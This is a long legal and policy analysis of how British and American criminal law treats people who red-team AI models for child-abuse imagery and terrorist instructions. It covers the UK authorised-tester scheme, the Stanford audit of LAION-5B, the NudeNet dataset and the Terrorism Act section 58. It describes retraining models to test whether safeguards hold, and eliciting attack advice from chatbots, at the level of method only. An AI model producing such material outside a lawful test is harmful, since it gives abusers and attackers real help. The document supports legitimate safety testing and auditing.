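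Their advice to researchers conflicts with ordinary scientific practice. Safeguards have to be current when each user downloads the model, so a model in a permanent archive becomes a greater legal risk as safeguards elsewhere improve. They recommend staged releases, archives that allow removal, and models that stay on the provider's own servers, where the provider can update them or shut them down. Following this advice reduces a team's risk of prosecution, but the model may have changed or disappeared by the time other researchers try to check it.

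## The British scheme for authorised testers

Britain has gone further than the United States towards making these tests legal. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received royal assent on 29 April 2026, a minister can give chosen people a defence for creating illegal images while they test an AI model. Researchers who get this permission will be able to do much more than before. The Act also bans the specialised models that offenders use and widens the ban on manuals, so researchers without permission will be able to do less.

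### Two wider bans

Section 72, the tool ban described earlier, bans making, adapting, supplying or possessing a generator of child abuse images. Ministers wanted it because British law banned the pictures but not the models that offenders fine-tune to make them. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, offenders train such models on abuse images or on the likeness of one child, and sell them to each other at a large profit. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed, found a webpage linking to models of 128 named victims. Someone with a model of a real child can make any number of new pictures of her, so the injury argument for possession offences applies more strongly to these models than to a single picture.

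The government also promises in the factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". Section 72 contains no exemption for developers, but they are protected because they don't usually make general image models for creating abuse images. Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026) records that Lord Davies of Gower, a Conservative, cited the Grok scandal when peers discussed the ban on 2 March 2026. The ban would probably not have applied to Grok, because it is also a general-purpose product.

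A safety researcher may face more legal risk than a developer, because testing whether a safeguard survives retraining means trying to turn the model into a generator. She would have to rely on the crime-prevention defence at trial. She couldn't avoid the offence by working abroad, since it applies to British nationals and institutions wherever they act. If her university committed the offence, any senior officer who had consented would also be guilty, so universities are likely to be cautious about approving such work.

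Section 75 extends a 2015 offence of possessing manuals on sexually abusing children. The existing offence covers advice on making indecent photographs of children but not pseudo-photographs, which include most realistic AI images. In 2023 the IWF found offenders sharing one guide to making abuse images with a mainstream image model and another to training models on existing abuse images. The extended offence covers guides like these. Researchers who collect misuse techniques would then possess forbidden material, and so might testers who keep detailed notes. Both would have a defence if they could prove a "legitimate reason" for having the item, but the generator offence has no equivalent defence.

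Neither ban was in force on 25 August 2026. Section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers choose when the bans start. The testing power in sections 111 and 112 took effect automatically on 29 June. This order is sensible because it lets ministers open the testing scheme before they ban generators, but the Act does not require them to do so. The timing matters most for research that needs a specialised model but produces no pictures, such as the screening method that feeds random noise through a model. Until section 72 starts, researchers can do that work without committing the generator offence. If section 72 starts before the scheme opens, they will have to stop or rely on the crime-prevention defence.

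### How the permission works

The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) begins its case for the scheme with IWF figures. Reports of AI-generated abuse material rose from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. Each report is a webpage, which can hold many images. The number of images and videos fell by about 14%, from 6,459 to 5,560, but those in the most serious category rose from 2,621 to 3,086. These figures don't measure how many images better testing would have prevented.

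The Home Office gave a more convincing reason in the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), which explained to Parliament why ministers needed the new powers. It said that developers who can't lawfully test a model can't tell when its safeguards fail or whether a fix has worked. Lord Hanson, the minister who presented the scheme to the Lords on 27 November 2025, made the same point. In that debate, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, the Liberal Democrat Baroness Doocey welcomed the measures but asked how they would keep pace with the technology. The government answered by putting very little detail in the Act and leaving the rest to ministers.

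Three things have to happen before anyone can test:

1. A minister drafts regulations that create the defence, after consulting the Scottish government and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice on matters within their powers.
2. Both Houses of Parliament approve the draft.
3. A minister authorises particular testers and sets their conditions.

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists what the regulations may contain. They can let the minister attach conditions to an authorisation, change those conditions later, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. They can require testers to pay fees to cover the government's costs, which the Home Office expects to include monitoring the testers. They can also make it a crime to break a condition, with a fine as the maximum penalty.

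Parliament has no say in whom the minister chooses. The Home Office described the choice of testers and conditions as "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". An earlier version of the bill let ministers authorise only the testing of image generators, and the regulations would have specified any tester outside the minister's own department. The government replaced that version in November 2025, arguing that the conditions will be technical, that the testers will change over time, and that delays in authorising them could leave gaps in testing. This is reasonable, since Parliament can take months to approve regulations. But a duty to publish the names of testers and their conditions would have caused no delay, and the Act doesn't contain one.

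The earlier version also expressly allowed testers to retain information. The Act doesn't mention retention, but it covers activities carried out "in connection with" a test, which probably include keeping the evidence for a while. The regulations will have to specify how long testers may keep it, which may affect whether another laboratory can check a result.

They will also have to settle what happens to a tester who breaks a condition. The Home Office said it might need fines for authorised testers who fail "substantially" to comply. The Act leaves open whether such a tester would only pay the fine or would also lose the defence. If she lost it, a mistake in storing her files could expose her to prosecution for every image she had made, which would probably worry a university lawyer more than the fee.

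No regulations, consultation or authorisation under section 111 had appeared publicly by early October 2026, though officials may have been consulting privately. The Act sets no deadline for the regulations. The government had promised to set up a group of experts to help design the safeguards.

### What an authorised tester could do

Section 112 lists the offences that the defence can cover, which span almost every step of the hypothetical image study. They include making, possessing and distributing abuse images, so a team could send its pictures to a reviewer who also had permission. The list also covers the generator and manual offences, extreme pornography, intimate images of adults who haven't consented, and the publication of obscene material. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies*, Hanson (2025) explained that the government had widened its original plan to include other kinds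 of abuse, such as a chatbot giving advice on grooming children.

The list contains no terrorism offence, so the scheme can't protect someone who tests whether a chatbot will write a terrorist manual. Ministers can change the list if both Houses agree, and the wording of this power doesn't restrict it to sexual offences. But the Home Office told Parliament that the power was meant to keep the list up to date with the law on prohibited images. Adding a terrorism offence would go well beyond that purpose.

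The definition of testing is narrower than the list of offences. A tester must be investigating whether a technology "may have been made or adapted" to create prohibited material, or testing whether someone could use it for that purpose. Measuring how often a model produces abuse images clearly qualifies. Retraining a model to see whether its safeguards hold probably does too. Training a filter on abuse images probably doesn't, because the aim is to build something rather than test whether a model can make the images. Auditing a dataset also seems to fall outside the definition, unless the audit is part of testing a model. The scheme would therefore help researchers evaluate models much more than it would help them build filters or audit datasets.

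Permission under the Act also doesn't give a tester access to a model. She can download an open model, but she needs a company's consent to test one it keeps private, especially before release. Even the government's testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) get access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the institute wrote in September 2026 that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

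### Academics, critics and publication

An independent academic could in principle become an authorised tester, because section 111 refers to "persons" without limiting the kind. But the Act gives nobody a right to apply, and the regulations don't have to create an application process. The government's examples of likely testers have been AI developers and child protection charities, including the IWF. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* expects "a small number of organisations" and mentions academia only among the groups that will advise on the conditions. The Home Office memorandum refers more loosely to organisations with a "legitimate need" to test. On that basis, a university with a secure laboratory could make a good case, perhaps in partnership with a charity, but a researcher without an institution probably couldn't.

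Ministers could also refuse permission to a critic. The Act doesn't list acceptable grounds for refusal, require ministers to give reasons, or create a right of appeal. A rejected applicant could ask a court to review the decision, and ministers have a legal duty to respect free expression. But it would be hard to prove that they refused her because of her views, since they could truthfully reply that they had room for only a few testers.

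The minister's power to withdraw approval may threaten testers' independence more than the power to refuse it. A tester who has spent a year building a secure laboratory needs continuing approval to use it, and the Act lists no grounds for refusing or withdrawing that approval. So she may soften an embarrassing report even if nobody asks her to. The government said that both the Technology Secretary and the Home Secretary would be able to designate testers. The Technology Secretary's department also tries to attract AI companies to Britain.

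Ministers need some discretion, because an offender might apply and a careless laboratory could leak what it makes. But ministers could deal with both risks by publishing requirements on staff vetting, secure storage and inspection, and giving written reasons for refusing anyone who fails to meet them. The scheme would then be closer to a safe harbour, although a tester would still need individual permission.

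The Act neither guarantees an authorised tester the right to publish her findings nor forbids it, so her freedom to publish depends on the conditions of her authorisation. The government's announced safeguards concern sensitive data, leaks of illegal content and the wellbeing of researchers. These would easily justify a ban on releasing the requests that worked. Requiring approval before she publishes a failure rate would be much harder to justify, because the rate contains no illegal material and gives an offender little help.

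If ministers required testers to get official permission before discussing their evidence, that would be a prior restraint, and the regulations could allow the state to fine a tester who ignored it. British image offences currently leave people free to publish any failure rate they can establish. The requirement would restrict the only people outside government with lawful first-hand evidence. Developers might not object, since they have other reasons to keep poor results private, but charities and universities would lose much of the value of testing.

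### Whether testing should be compulsory

The NSPCC, a large British children's charity, welcomed the proposal but said the law must require developers to test their models, according to The Independent's *Law change set to allow AI testing* (2025). In the Lords, Baroness Kidron and three other peers proposed an amendment with a similar aim. One supporter called the testing defence "permission, not obligation" and said permission was not enough, according to Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill*. Another said developers must not release highly capable models "without first explicitly checking" whether people could use them to make abuse images, according to Parallel Parliament.

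The amendment, set out in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* papers, would have required online services, including AI models, to assess the risk that people would use them to create abuse images. Companies under the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on harmful online content, would have had two working days to report a risk to Ofcom, the communications regulator, and 14 days to reduce it. The amendment would have held other companies to the same standard through the National Crime Agency. The Act as passed contains none of these requirements.

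Its supporters were probably right that permission won't make every company test. Few developers publish results even for the explicit-content tests they can already run lawfully. Some companies will use the new defence because they want safer products, but those with the weakest safeguards have the most reason to avoid a test that could produce evidence against them.

A general duty to test by generating images would multiply the risk of leaks, because hundreds of developers would be making material that the government wants few organisations to hold. The peers' amendment avoided this by requiring a risk assessment rather than a particular test. A developer could have complied by testing with lawful stand-ins, but the regulator would then have had to judge how much those tests proved. Parliament could instead require developers to submit their models to an authorised laboratory before release.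 That would allow direct testing of every model while keeping the images in a few places, though the laboratories would need enough money and staff to avoid holding up releases.

Ministers can impose compulsory duties by a different route. Ofcom says that images a chatbot creates without searching the internet are generally outside the Online Safety Act unless they are pornographic or users can share them on the service. Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the government said it would bring chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* now lets ministers do this by regulation. They must report progress to Parliament by 31 December 2026 unless they have already produced draft regulations.

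Because the testing scheme has no such deadline, companies could have a duty to reduce the risk of illegal images before anyone outside government can lawfully measure it. They would have to use proxy tests, or reports of what users had created, to show that they comply. The new duties would also apply only to internet services that generate content. They don't seem to cover a model that someone downloads and runs on a home computer, which is how offenders make much of this material.

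### Models that offenders have already changed

The government presented the scheme mainly as a way to test models before release, as did the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. An offender can still retrain a model that passed every test, and AISI cautions that checking a base model before release "cannot fully prevent misuse", particularly if people can run the model on their own machines.

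This is a strong objection to relying on tests of the model as the developer ships it. It has less force against tests that imitate what offenders do to the model afterwards. An authorised tester could retrain a model before its release and measure how much data and effort it took to make it produce abuse images. If a few dozen pictures and an afternoon were enough, the developer would have a good reason to keep the model on its own servers. Such a test still couldn't anticipate every method offenders might invent later.

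AISI and the nonprofit Thorn have published a voluntary safety protocol for developers and the websites that host models, which also covers the period after release. It gives developers principles for building models that are harder to prompt or adapt for abuse images, and gives hosts suggestions on monitoring, access controls and responding to misuse. It also lists unsolved problems, such as reliably detecting abuse images in training data and model outputs.

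Authorised testers could also help hosts, because section 111 allows them to investigate whether a model already in circulation was made for creating abuse images. A host that suspected an uploaded file could ask a tester to examine it, remove it if the tester confirmed the suspicion, and use its hash to block exact copies. An offender could get round the hash by altering the file slightly, so the tester would have to keep examining new versions. The host still could not see models that offenders share privately.

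## Illegal images found in training datasets

The British scheme probably won't cover people who audit training data, but one well-known audit needed no special permission. In December 2023 David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported that a public dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion contained links to more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse, none of which he could lawfully look at.

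### Checking links instead of images

The dataset, LAION-5B, came from LAION, a German nonprofit that collects training material from the open web. It has about 5.85 billion entries, which describe pictures but don't include them. Each entry gives a picture's web address, caption and size, along with scores from LAION's software, including one for how likely the picture is to be sexually explicit. Anyone who wants to train a model on the dataset has to download the pictures, and then possesses whatever was at those addresses. An auditor can do much of the work using only the entries, without downloading the pictures.

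Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined hash matching with a search for similar entries and a classifier. He explained the procedure in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

1. He selected the entries most likely to be illegal, using their captions and LAION's scores for explicit content.
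2. He sent their addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches a picture and compares its perceptual hash with those of known abuse images. His own computers downloaded nothing.
3. He passed the addresses of any matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity whose staff may view such images. They confirmed or rejected each match, or recorded that they couldn't tell the person's age.
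4. He searched the dataset for entries similar to the confirmed ones. It already included embeddings of the pictures, so he could do this without opening any. The search produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.
5. He ran a classifier from the nonprofit Thorn on pictures that PhotoDNA had not recognised, and C3P checked those with the highest scores.

NCMEC, the American reporting hotline, also gave him access to exact hashes of known images, which he compared with hashes in the dataset's metadata. This required no downloading, but an exact hash changes completely if anyone alters the file, so the comparison misses resized copies.

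PhotoDNA accepted about five requests a second by default. At that rate, checking every entry would have taken about 37 years, so Thiel had to choose which entries to check. His results therefore can't show what share of the whole dataset was illegal.

The classifier step is the hardest to reconcile with possession law. Thiel told Hendrix that his team only fingerprinted the images, but he also said it set up a temporary cloud environment to run the classifier, and the images presumably passed through it. The team may therefore have briefly held illegal images without knowing which ones they were. That would probably not be a federal offence, because the statute requires knowledge. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* states that the researchers did not view any abuse content.

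### What the counts measure

Thiel found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside bodies confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). The other 2,218 may also have been illegal, since C3P confirmed matches only where it could. Thiel's report called the total a significant undercount because about 30% of the links he checked were dead, hash lists are incomplete, and LAION's scores were not very accurate. He told Hendrix his "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times as high.

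LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before the report's official publication date. A cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, followed on 30 August 2024, with 2,236 suspect links removed. To find these links, LAION compared hashes from C3P, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and Thiel with exact hashes it had computed for its own entries in early 2023 (LAION, 2024), so nobody there had to open a suspect link.

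| Source of hashes | Number of hashes | Links matched in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| Total reported by LAION | | 2,236 |

The three rows add up to 2,861, presumably because some links matched more than one list. Thiel's short list did best because it came from his audit of the same dataset. The difference between the two charities is more surprising. If LAION had used only the IWF's list, it would have found 18 links among 5.8 billion entries and could have reported in good faith that the dataset was almost clean. A hash audit counts the entries in a dataset that match a given list, so the result depends heavily on whose list the auditor can get.

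LAION called 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on links to images known to its partners, and said this figure refuted claims of many thousands. This goes too far, because exact hashes miss altered copies of known images, and no list includes abuse images that nobody has found yet. LAION's argument that many of the 2,236 links were probably dead by 2024 is more convincing, but those links may still have worked when developers downloaded the images for training in 2022.

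Cleaning a public dataset can also reveal which entries were suspect. If LAION had removed only the suspect links, anyone with an old copy could have compared the two versions and obtained a list of abuse images. Thiel told Hendrix that he began the project expecting simply to remove the bad entries, then realised that the record of changes would be a guide to the material. LAION therefore also removed tens of millions of entries with high scores for explicit content and suspicious captions. The less heavily filtered version lost about 65 million entries, of which only about one in 29,000 had matched a hash. Other holders of the dataset can delete everything that LAION deleted without learning which links were suspect, but they also can't check LAION's judgement about any particular link.

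### A dataset that contained the pictures

NudeNet posed a more direct problem because it contained the images themselves. Researchers used its more than 700,000 pictures, taken from social media, image hosts and pornography sites, to train software that detects nudity. It had been available on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers, since June 2019. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) announced that nearly 680 of the pictures were known or suspected abuse images or other harmful material showing minors. More than 120 showed victims whom the authorities had identified or C3P already knew, according to C3P's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*. Academic Torrents removed the dataset after C3P sent it a notice.

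That is about one picture in 1,000, compared with one confirmed image per 5.8 million entries in LAION-5B. Most of the gap probably exists because NudeNet's creators set out to gather explicit pictures, and because C3P could examine the files themselves, whereas Thiel could check only a selection of links that still worked.

C3P found more than 250 academic works that had cited NudeNet, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 works C3P examined, 13 had used the dataset and 29 had relied on the classifier or model, which researchers can run without possessing the images. The number of teams that possessed the images is therefore probably well below 250, but some teams had stored abuse images, perhaps for years, to build tools that keep such images off the internet.

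C3P investigated because of a tip from Mark Russo, an independent developer. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that Russo was making an app that detects explicit images on a user's device. He wanted to measure its accuracy on NudeNet, which he believed contained only images of adults, and unzipped the dataset into his Google Drive. On 31 July 2025 Google suspended his account, which cut him off from 14 years of email and the services that ran his apps and their advertising. He appealed the same day and explained where the pictures had come from. Google rejected that appeal and a second one.

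Russo also reported the dataset to NCMEC and C3P. His accounts stayed closed after C3P confirmed the problem and Academic Torrents removed the files. Google reinstated him only after 404 Media asked about the case, and admitted that it should have recognised the upload as "non-malicious" during its review. 404 Media knew of no other developer who had been banned for using NudeNet, or whose report about it had led an organisation to investigate.

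No prosecutor was involved, and Google didn't have to prove that Russo knew what he had. Pfefferkorn said on the Stanford Law School podcast *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM* that providers can be fined for failing to report an illegal image but generally face no liability for reporting an innocent one. This explains the quick suspension but not the two rejected appeals, since Google could have checked Russo's explanation by comparing his files with a public dataset. A legal safe harbour for researchers would bind prosecutors but not Google, so it would not have restored his email.

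### Delete, report or keep

In the United States, section 2252A punishes only people who knowingly possess abuse images, so 404 Media's 2023 statement that even accidental possession is a federal crime is too broad. Someone who downloaded LAION-5B's pictures in 2022 with no idea that any were illegal had not committed the offence, but a researcher who discovers what she has possesses the images knowingly from then on. Pfefferkorn argued on the podcast that any new law against possessing models trained on abuse images should also protect people who don't know what they have.

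A researcher who finds illegal images in a dataset is probably safest deleting them at once, but this doesn't give her complete legal protection. The small-number defence covers fewer than three images, and the NudeNet dataset contained hundreds. A prosecutor would struggle, though, to justify charging someone for the minutes it took to delete them. Deleting the images from her copy also leaves them in everyone else's.

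Reporting illegal images gets them removed from other copies of the dataset. Thiel told Hendrix that anyone who found such images in LAION-5B would have had a legal obligation to report them. But Pfefferkorn describes the federal duty as falling on electronic service providers, such as social networks and cloud storage companies, which must report apparent abuse images to NCMEC when they become aware of them. A university team that has only downloaded a dataset probably isn't a provider, so its report would be voluntary.

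Kale and colleagues note that AI developers and the companies that host AI tools also have a legal duty to retain material. University researchers have no comparable permission and risk prosecution if they preserve the same evidence.

A researcher who deletes an illegal picture can still record the dataset's name and version, the file name and the hash, which would let a hotline find the picture in its own copy of the dataset. For a public dataset, this is nearly as good as keeping the picture, as long as somebody else still has the data. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) could examine NudeNet because the dataset was still online when Russo reported it. If a researcher has just generated the picture with a model, there is no other copy, so deleting it destroys the only direct evidence.

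Together, the rules give companies a reason not to search for abuse images. Providers have no duty to search, but if they do and find something, they can have a duty to report it and may face criminal liability. Marcus Rogers, a cybersecurity specialist at Purdue University, told 404 Media that "companies just don't want to know". Bryce Westlake, a forensic scientist, suspected that dataset makers keep quiet because the public will accept only zero abuse images, which he thinks is impossible to achieve. Neither had evidence of what companies were thinking, but the incentive they describe does exist.

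Amazon did check training data for abuse images, but its reports were of little use. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports marked "Generative AI", 380,000 of them from Amazon. Newspapers and politicians took this as evidence of a flood of AI-made abuse images. In January 2026, Bloomberg revealed that Amazon had been scanning training data for known images and that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* called the misunderstanding "mindboggling". The error persists in Kale and colleagues' 2026 paper, which cites more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material for those six months.

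Amazon had deliberately set its scanner to flag too much, which it said produced a high percentage of false positives. According to NCMEC, the reports contained neither the files nor their hashes, so its staff couldn't tell which matches were real. A duty to retain the files is of little use if investigators can't tell which ones are worth requesting. Amazon may still have met its legal obligations, because NCMEC says no rule specifies what information a report must include.

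### When deletion removes the evidence

Fast deletion protects the children in the pictures but also makes findings about a dataset harder to check. LAION pointed out in its 2024 announcement that no third party had rechecked Thiel's count of 1,008 images since he published it. C3P had validated those images before publication, so the count doesn't depend only on Thiel. Anyone who repeated the audit today would probably find fewer working links, and couldn't easily tell whether Thiel had made mistakes or websites had removed the pictures.

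Deletion also makes it harder to learn what the images did to the models. In his report, Thiel concluded that abuse images in the training data probably influenced what Stable Diffusion could produce, beyond its ability to combine innocent pictures of children with adult pornography, but he did not measure the effect. He told Hendrix that some researchers still needed to study how the material had affected the model, and that they would need a safe way to do so. Meanwhile, LAION was urging everyone with the old dataset to delete it or remove the suspect links. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) stated that European privacy law required the abuse data to be deleted immediately.

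The loss is smaller for studies that used NudeNet. The suspect images make up about 0.1% of the dataset, so a team that repeated an old experiment on a cleaned copy would probably get almost the same result. The loss matters more when the finding is about the illegal images themselves.

A hotline could preserve the evidence for the researcher. She would send it the addresses, hashes and dates, and it would save copies and confirm what they showed before asking websites to remove the images. These steps would delay removal, and people could keep viewing the images in the meantime, so the hotline would have to work quickly. A second hotline could later recheck a sample. But the researcher could delete everything she had, and her count could still be checked.

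LAION also complained that it had learned of Stanford's findings from Bloomberg one day before publication, although the audit had begun in September. The complaint seems fair, because an earlier warning could have stopped months of further downloads. Thiel would still have had his evidence, since the pictures were on other people's websites and would have stayed there after LAION took down its list. An early warning is riskier with a collection like NudeNet, because withdrawing the dataset also removes the pictures that a hotline needs to examine.

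Private warnings don't always work quickly, however. In August 2022 someone reported a suspicious LAION-5B entry on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets. Seven months later, a LAION engineer replied that the link was dead and that he had removed the entry anyway.

### Who can use an intermediary, and for what

Thiel's audit and LAION's cleaning both depended on trusted intermediaries that may lawfully hold or view material the researcher can't. Thiel's group already used PhotoDNA to screen the social media posts it collected, and LAION already had a partnership with the IWF. Thiel said on the podcast that access to PhotoDNA had historically been limited to a fairly small number of online platforms, though new platforms can get it. A lone developer like Russo has no obvious way to check a dataset before storing it. Russo learned of the problem when Google's scanner flagged his dataset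 and he lost his account.

404 Media describes several other arrangements. Westlake sends some of his work to colleagues in Canada, including C3P, because, he says, Canadian law has exceptions for research. The IWF has an agreement with the Crown Prosecution Service, the main prosecuting authority in England and Wales, that lets it download, view and keep abuse images for its work. Rogers and his Purdue colleague Kathryn Seigfried-Spellar have law enforcement status from the local authorities. They handle the images in a secure police facility with surveillance cameras and its own protected network.

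The Purdue arrangement gives researchers more access than an intermediary would, because they can examine the evidence themselves. Few universities could copy it, and researchers who rely on police permission may find it awkward to criticise the police. The arrangement also hasn't removed the fear of collecting illegal images by accident. Seigfried-Spellar studies hands, which often appear in abuse images and can identify a person as reliably as a face. She could collect pictures of adults' hands from sexual forums on Reddit, but she won't, because she can't verify that everyone who posts there is over 18. This is one of the few documented cases of a researcher giving up data for this reason.

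Intermediaries are much better at recognising known abuse images, which they can match by hash, than new ones. Finding new images takes far more time because a classifier has to pick out likely candidates and a person with permission has to look at them. C3P is allowed to view such images, but its review of NudeNet did not search for material it didn't already know about, so the true number of abuse images in that dataset could be higher than 680.

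Hash lists also keep growing. LAION checked its cleaned dataset against the lists available in July 2024, so the dataset could still contain a picture that police found in 2025. Thiel noticed the same gap on social networks. Many of them scan pictures only at upload, so they miss older pictures whose hashes were added to the lists later. Datasets need to be rechecked regularly, and anyone who calls one clean should say when they checked it and against which lists.

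Thiel said in early 2024 that offenders were using AI to produce thousands of new illegal images a day, and hotlines can't classify them that fast. The next large web scrape will probably collect many that are on no list. Filtering will then depend more on classifiers, and it is unclear how much protection a partly cleaned dataset gives.

An intermediary also can't audit data that a developer keeps private. Thiel could examine LAION-5B because LAION had published it, and he worried that people would blame open datasets for a problem that closed ones probably share. He wants developers to open their training data to similar checks. Without such checks, a company that publishes its data risks being publicly exposed and having to withdraw it, while one that keeps its data private can decide whether to search it and how much to reveal.

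## Terrorist manuals and chatbots that can write them

Safety testers who work with text instead of pictures can also commit a possession offence. In the UK, section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it a crime to have information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse. Chatbots can sometimes write such information on request. Unlike the British and American image laws, section 58 lists academic research as an excuse.

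### What section 58 covers

A person commits the offence by collecting or recording information "likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism, by possessing a document or record that contains such information, or by viewing one online. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison.

The Act originally set a maximum sentence of 10 years and did not make it an offence merely to view a document online. Parliament changed both in a 2019 Act, which also gave the first examples of a reasonable excuse. One covers people who did not know, and had no reason to believe, that a document contained such information. The others cover "work as a journalist" and "academic research". The list isn't exhaustive, so a defendant can offer a different excuse.

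Read literally, the section could apply to a railway timetable, because a bomber might find one useful. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, read it more narrowly in *Regina v G; Regina v J* (2009), usually shortened to *R v G*. It held that the information must by its nature be designed to give practical help to someone committing or preparing a terrorist act. Solicitors Journal's *Being unreasonable* describes this as material "for which an explanation is required". Prosecutors must prove that the defendant had the material and knew what kind of information it contained, but not that the defendant had a terrorist purpose.

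G was a prisoner with paranoid schizophrenia who had collected diagrams and drawn up plans to bomb a local army centre. He said he did it to upset the prison officers. J had digital material on terrorist training and gave different excuses for different items. He pleaded guilty to four charges under section 58 but withdrew those pleas after the Court of Appeal decided *R v K* in 2008, according to *R v G; R v J*, a case note from the barristers' chambers 5KBW.

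In *R v K*, the Court of Appeal had accepted any purpose other than terrorism as a reasonable excuse, even a criminal one. Solicitors Journal pointed out that a man with explosives and plans of the Bank of England could have escaped a terrorism conviction by showing that he meant to rob it. The Lords overruled *R v K* and held that upsetting prison officers was not a reasonable excuse, and that G's illness could not make it one. An AI tester therefore needs an excuse that a jury would consider reasonable, and showing that she isn't a terrorist is not enough.

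Section 58 requires the defendant to "prove" her excuse, but under section 118 of the same Act she only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue. The prosecution must then disprove the excuse beyond reasonable doubt. This puts her in a better position than a tester charged under the ban on image generators, who would have to prove the crime-prevention defence.

### The Nottingham arrests

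In May 2008 Rizwaan Sabir, a master's student at the University of Nottingham, was working on a PhD proposal about counter-terrorism. He downloaded an al-Qaeda training manual from a US government website and emailed it to a friend who was helping him draft the proposal, according to BBC News' *Police agree £20,000 payment over Rizwaan Sabir arrest*. The friend, Hicham Yezza, worked in the university's administration.

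Another member of staff found the 140-page manual on Yezza's computer, and the university called the police (Islamophobia Watch, *Rizwaan Sabir wins compensation from police*). Officers arrested Yezza and Sabir and released them without charge on 20 May. They had been held for six days according to Newman (2008, *Nottingham scholar held for 6 days under anti-terror law*), or seven according to later reports. The authorities immediately re-arrested Yezza on immigration charges.

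Sabir sued for false imprisonment, and in 2011 Nottinghamshire Police settled out of court and paid him £20,000. The force apologised for stopping and searching him, but maintained that the arrest had been necessary and proportionate. Because the case settled, no court ruled on that claim.

Few researchers will have a better excuse than Sabir did. The manual was in the university's library, and he said his lecturers had confirmed he had legitimate academic reasons for downloading it, according to Times Higher Education's *Police pay £20k to Nottingham student arrested over terror manual* (2011). The legal defence was also unusually wide that May, because the Court of Appeal had decided *R v K* a few months earlier and the Lords had not yet overruled it. But the police can arrest someone on suspicion and check the explanation afterwards, so having a good defence for trial did not keep Sabir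 out of custody.

One case can't show how often this happens. Parliament has since added academic research to the section, which gives officers a clearer reason to ring a supervisor before arresting anyone. An AI tester might still find it harder than Sabir did to clear her name. Investigators could trace his manual to a public website, but a text written by a chatbot has no published original and could look like her own plan. A registered study plan and a log of her requests would help too.

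Universities may also become more cautious after a case like this. Rod Thornton, a lecturer at Nottingham, publicly attacked the university's conduct. Jane Fae, writing for Index on Censorship, accused the university of a "witch hunt" against academics who questioned its commitment to free speech.

### A tester who saves a chatbot's answer

A university researcher might ask a chatbot how to carry out an attack and save the instructions it gives as evidence. Jonathan Hall examined how the law applies to AI while he was the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, an official who reports each year on how terrorism laws work. His report *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025) cites no court ruling on a chatbot's output, so what follows is analysis, some of it his.

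Hall thinks section 58 applies to practical attack advice from a chatbot as it does to the same advice in a manual. A general essay about extremism would fall outside the section. It is harder to say whether the section covers an answer that looks like instructions but is wrong. A court might decide that such an answer would help nobody, or that it is still the kind of information the section prohibits. If a study grades each answer by how much it would help an attacker, every high grade is evidence against the researcher that the section covers that answer.

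A researcher who saves a chatbot's answer makes and possesses a record. It is less clear whether she commits an offence by only reading the answer on the chatbot's website. The viewing offence requires a "document or record", and Hall doubts that every exchange with a model involves one. She could reduce her risk by noting only whether the chatbot complied, not what it wrote, unless the website keeps the conversation in her account. But then she would have no answers to show anyone who questioned her results.

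The researcher also knows what she has, because she asked for it. But if software sends 10,000 requests and nobody reads the replies, she may not know which files contain instructions. Even then, she would struggle to use the excuse for people who had "no reason to believe" they had such information, since she ran the test to find out whether the chatbot would provide it.

A university researcher's best defence is that she was doing academic research, and a properly planned study should qualify. A tester at an AI company may not be able to rely on that example, but she could argue that safety testing is itself a reasonable excuse, and a jury might well accept this. Someone who tests chatbots at home as a hobby would find this harder to argue. None of the three can get permission in advance under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, because the Act's testing power does not cover terrorism offences.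 The academic excuse covers only what a person does for research, so it might not protect a researcher who keeps the text for years after her study ends.

Peer review is easier here than in a study of illegal images. A reviewer who receives the text also possesses it, but can offer the same academic excuse as the researcher. Distributing such material is a separate offence if the sender intends it to help someone prepare or commit terrorism, or is reckless about whether it will. A researcher who sends it securely to one reviewer should be able to show that she had no such intention and was not reckless.

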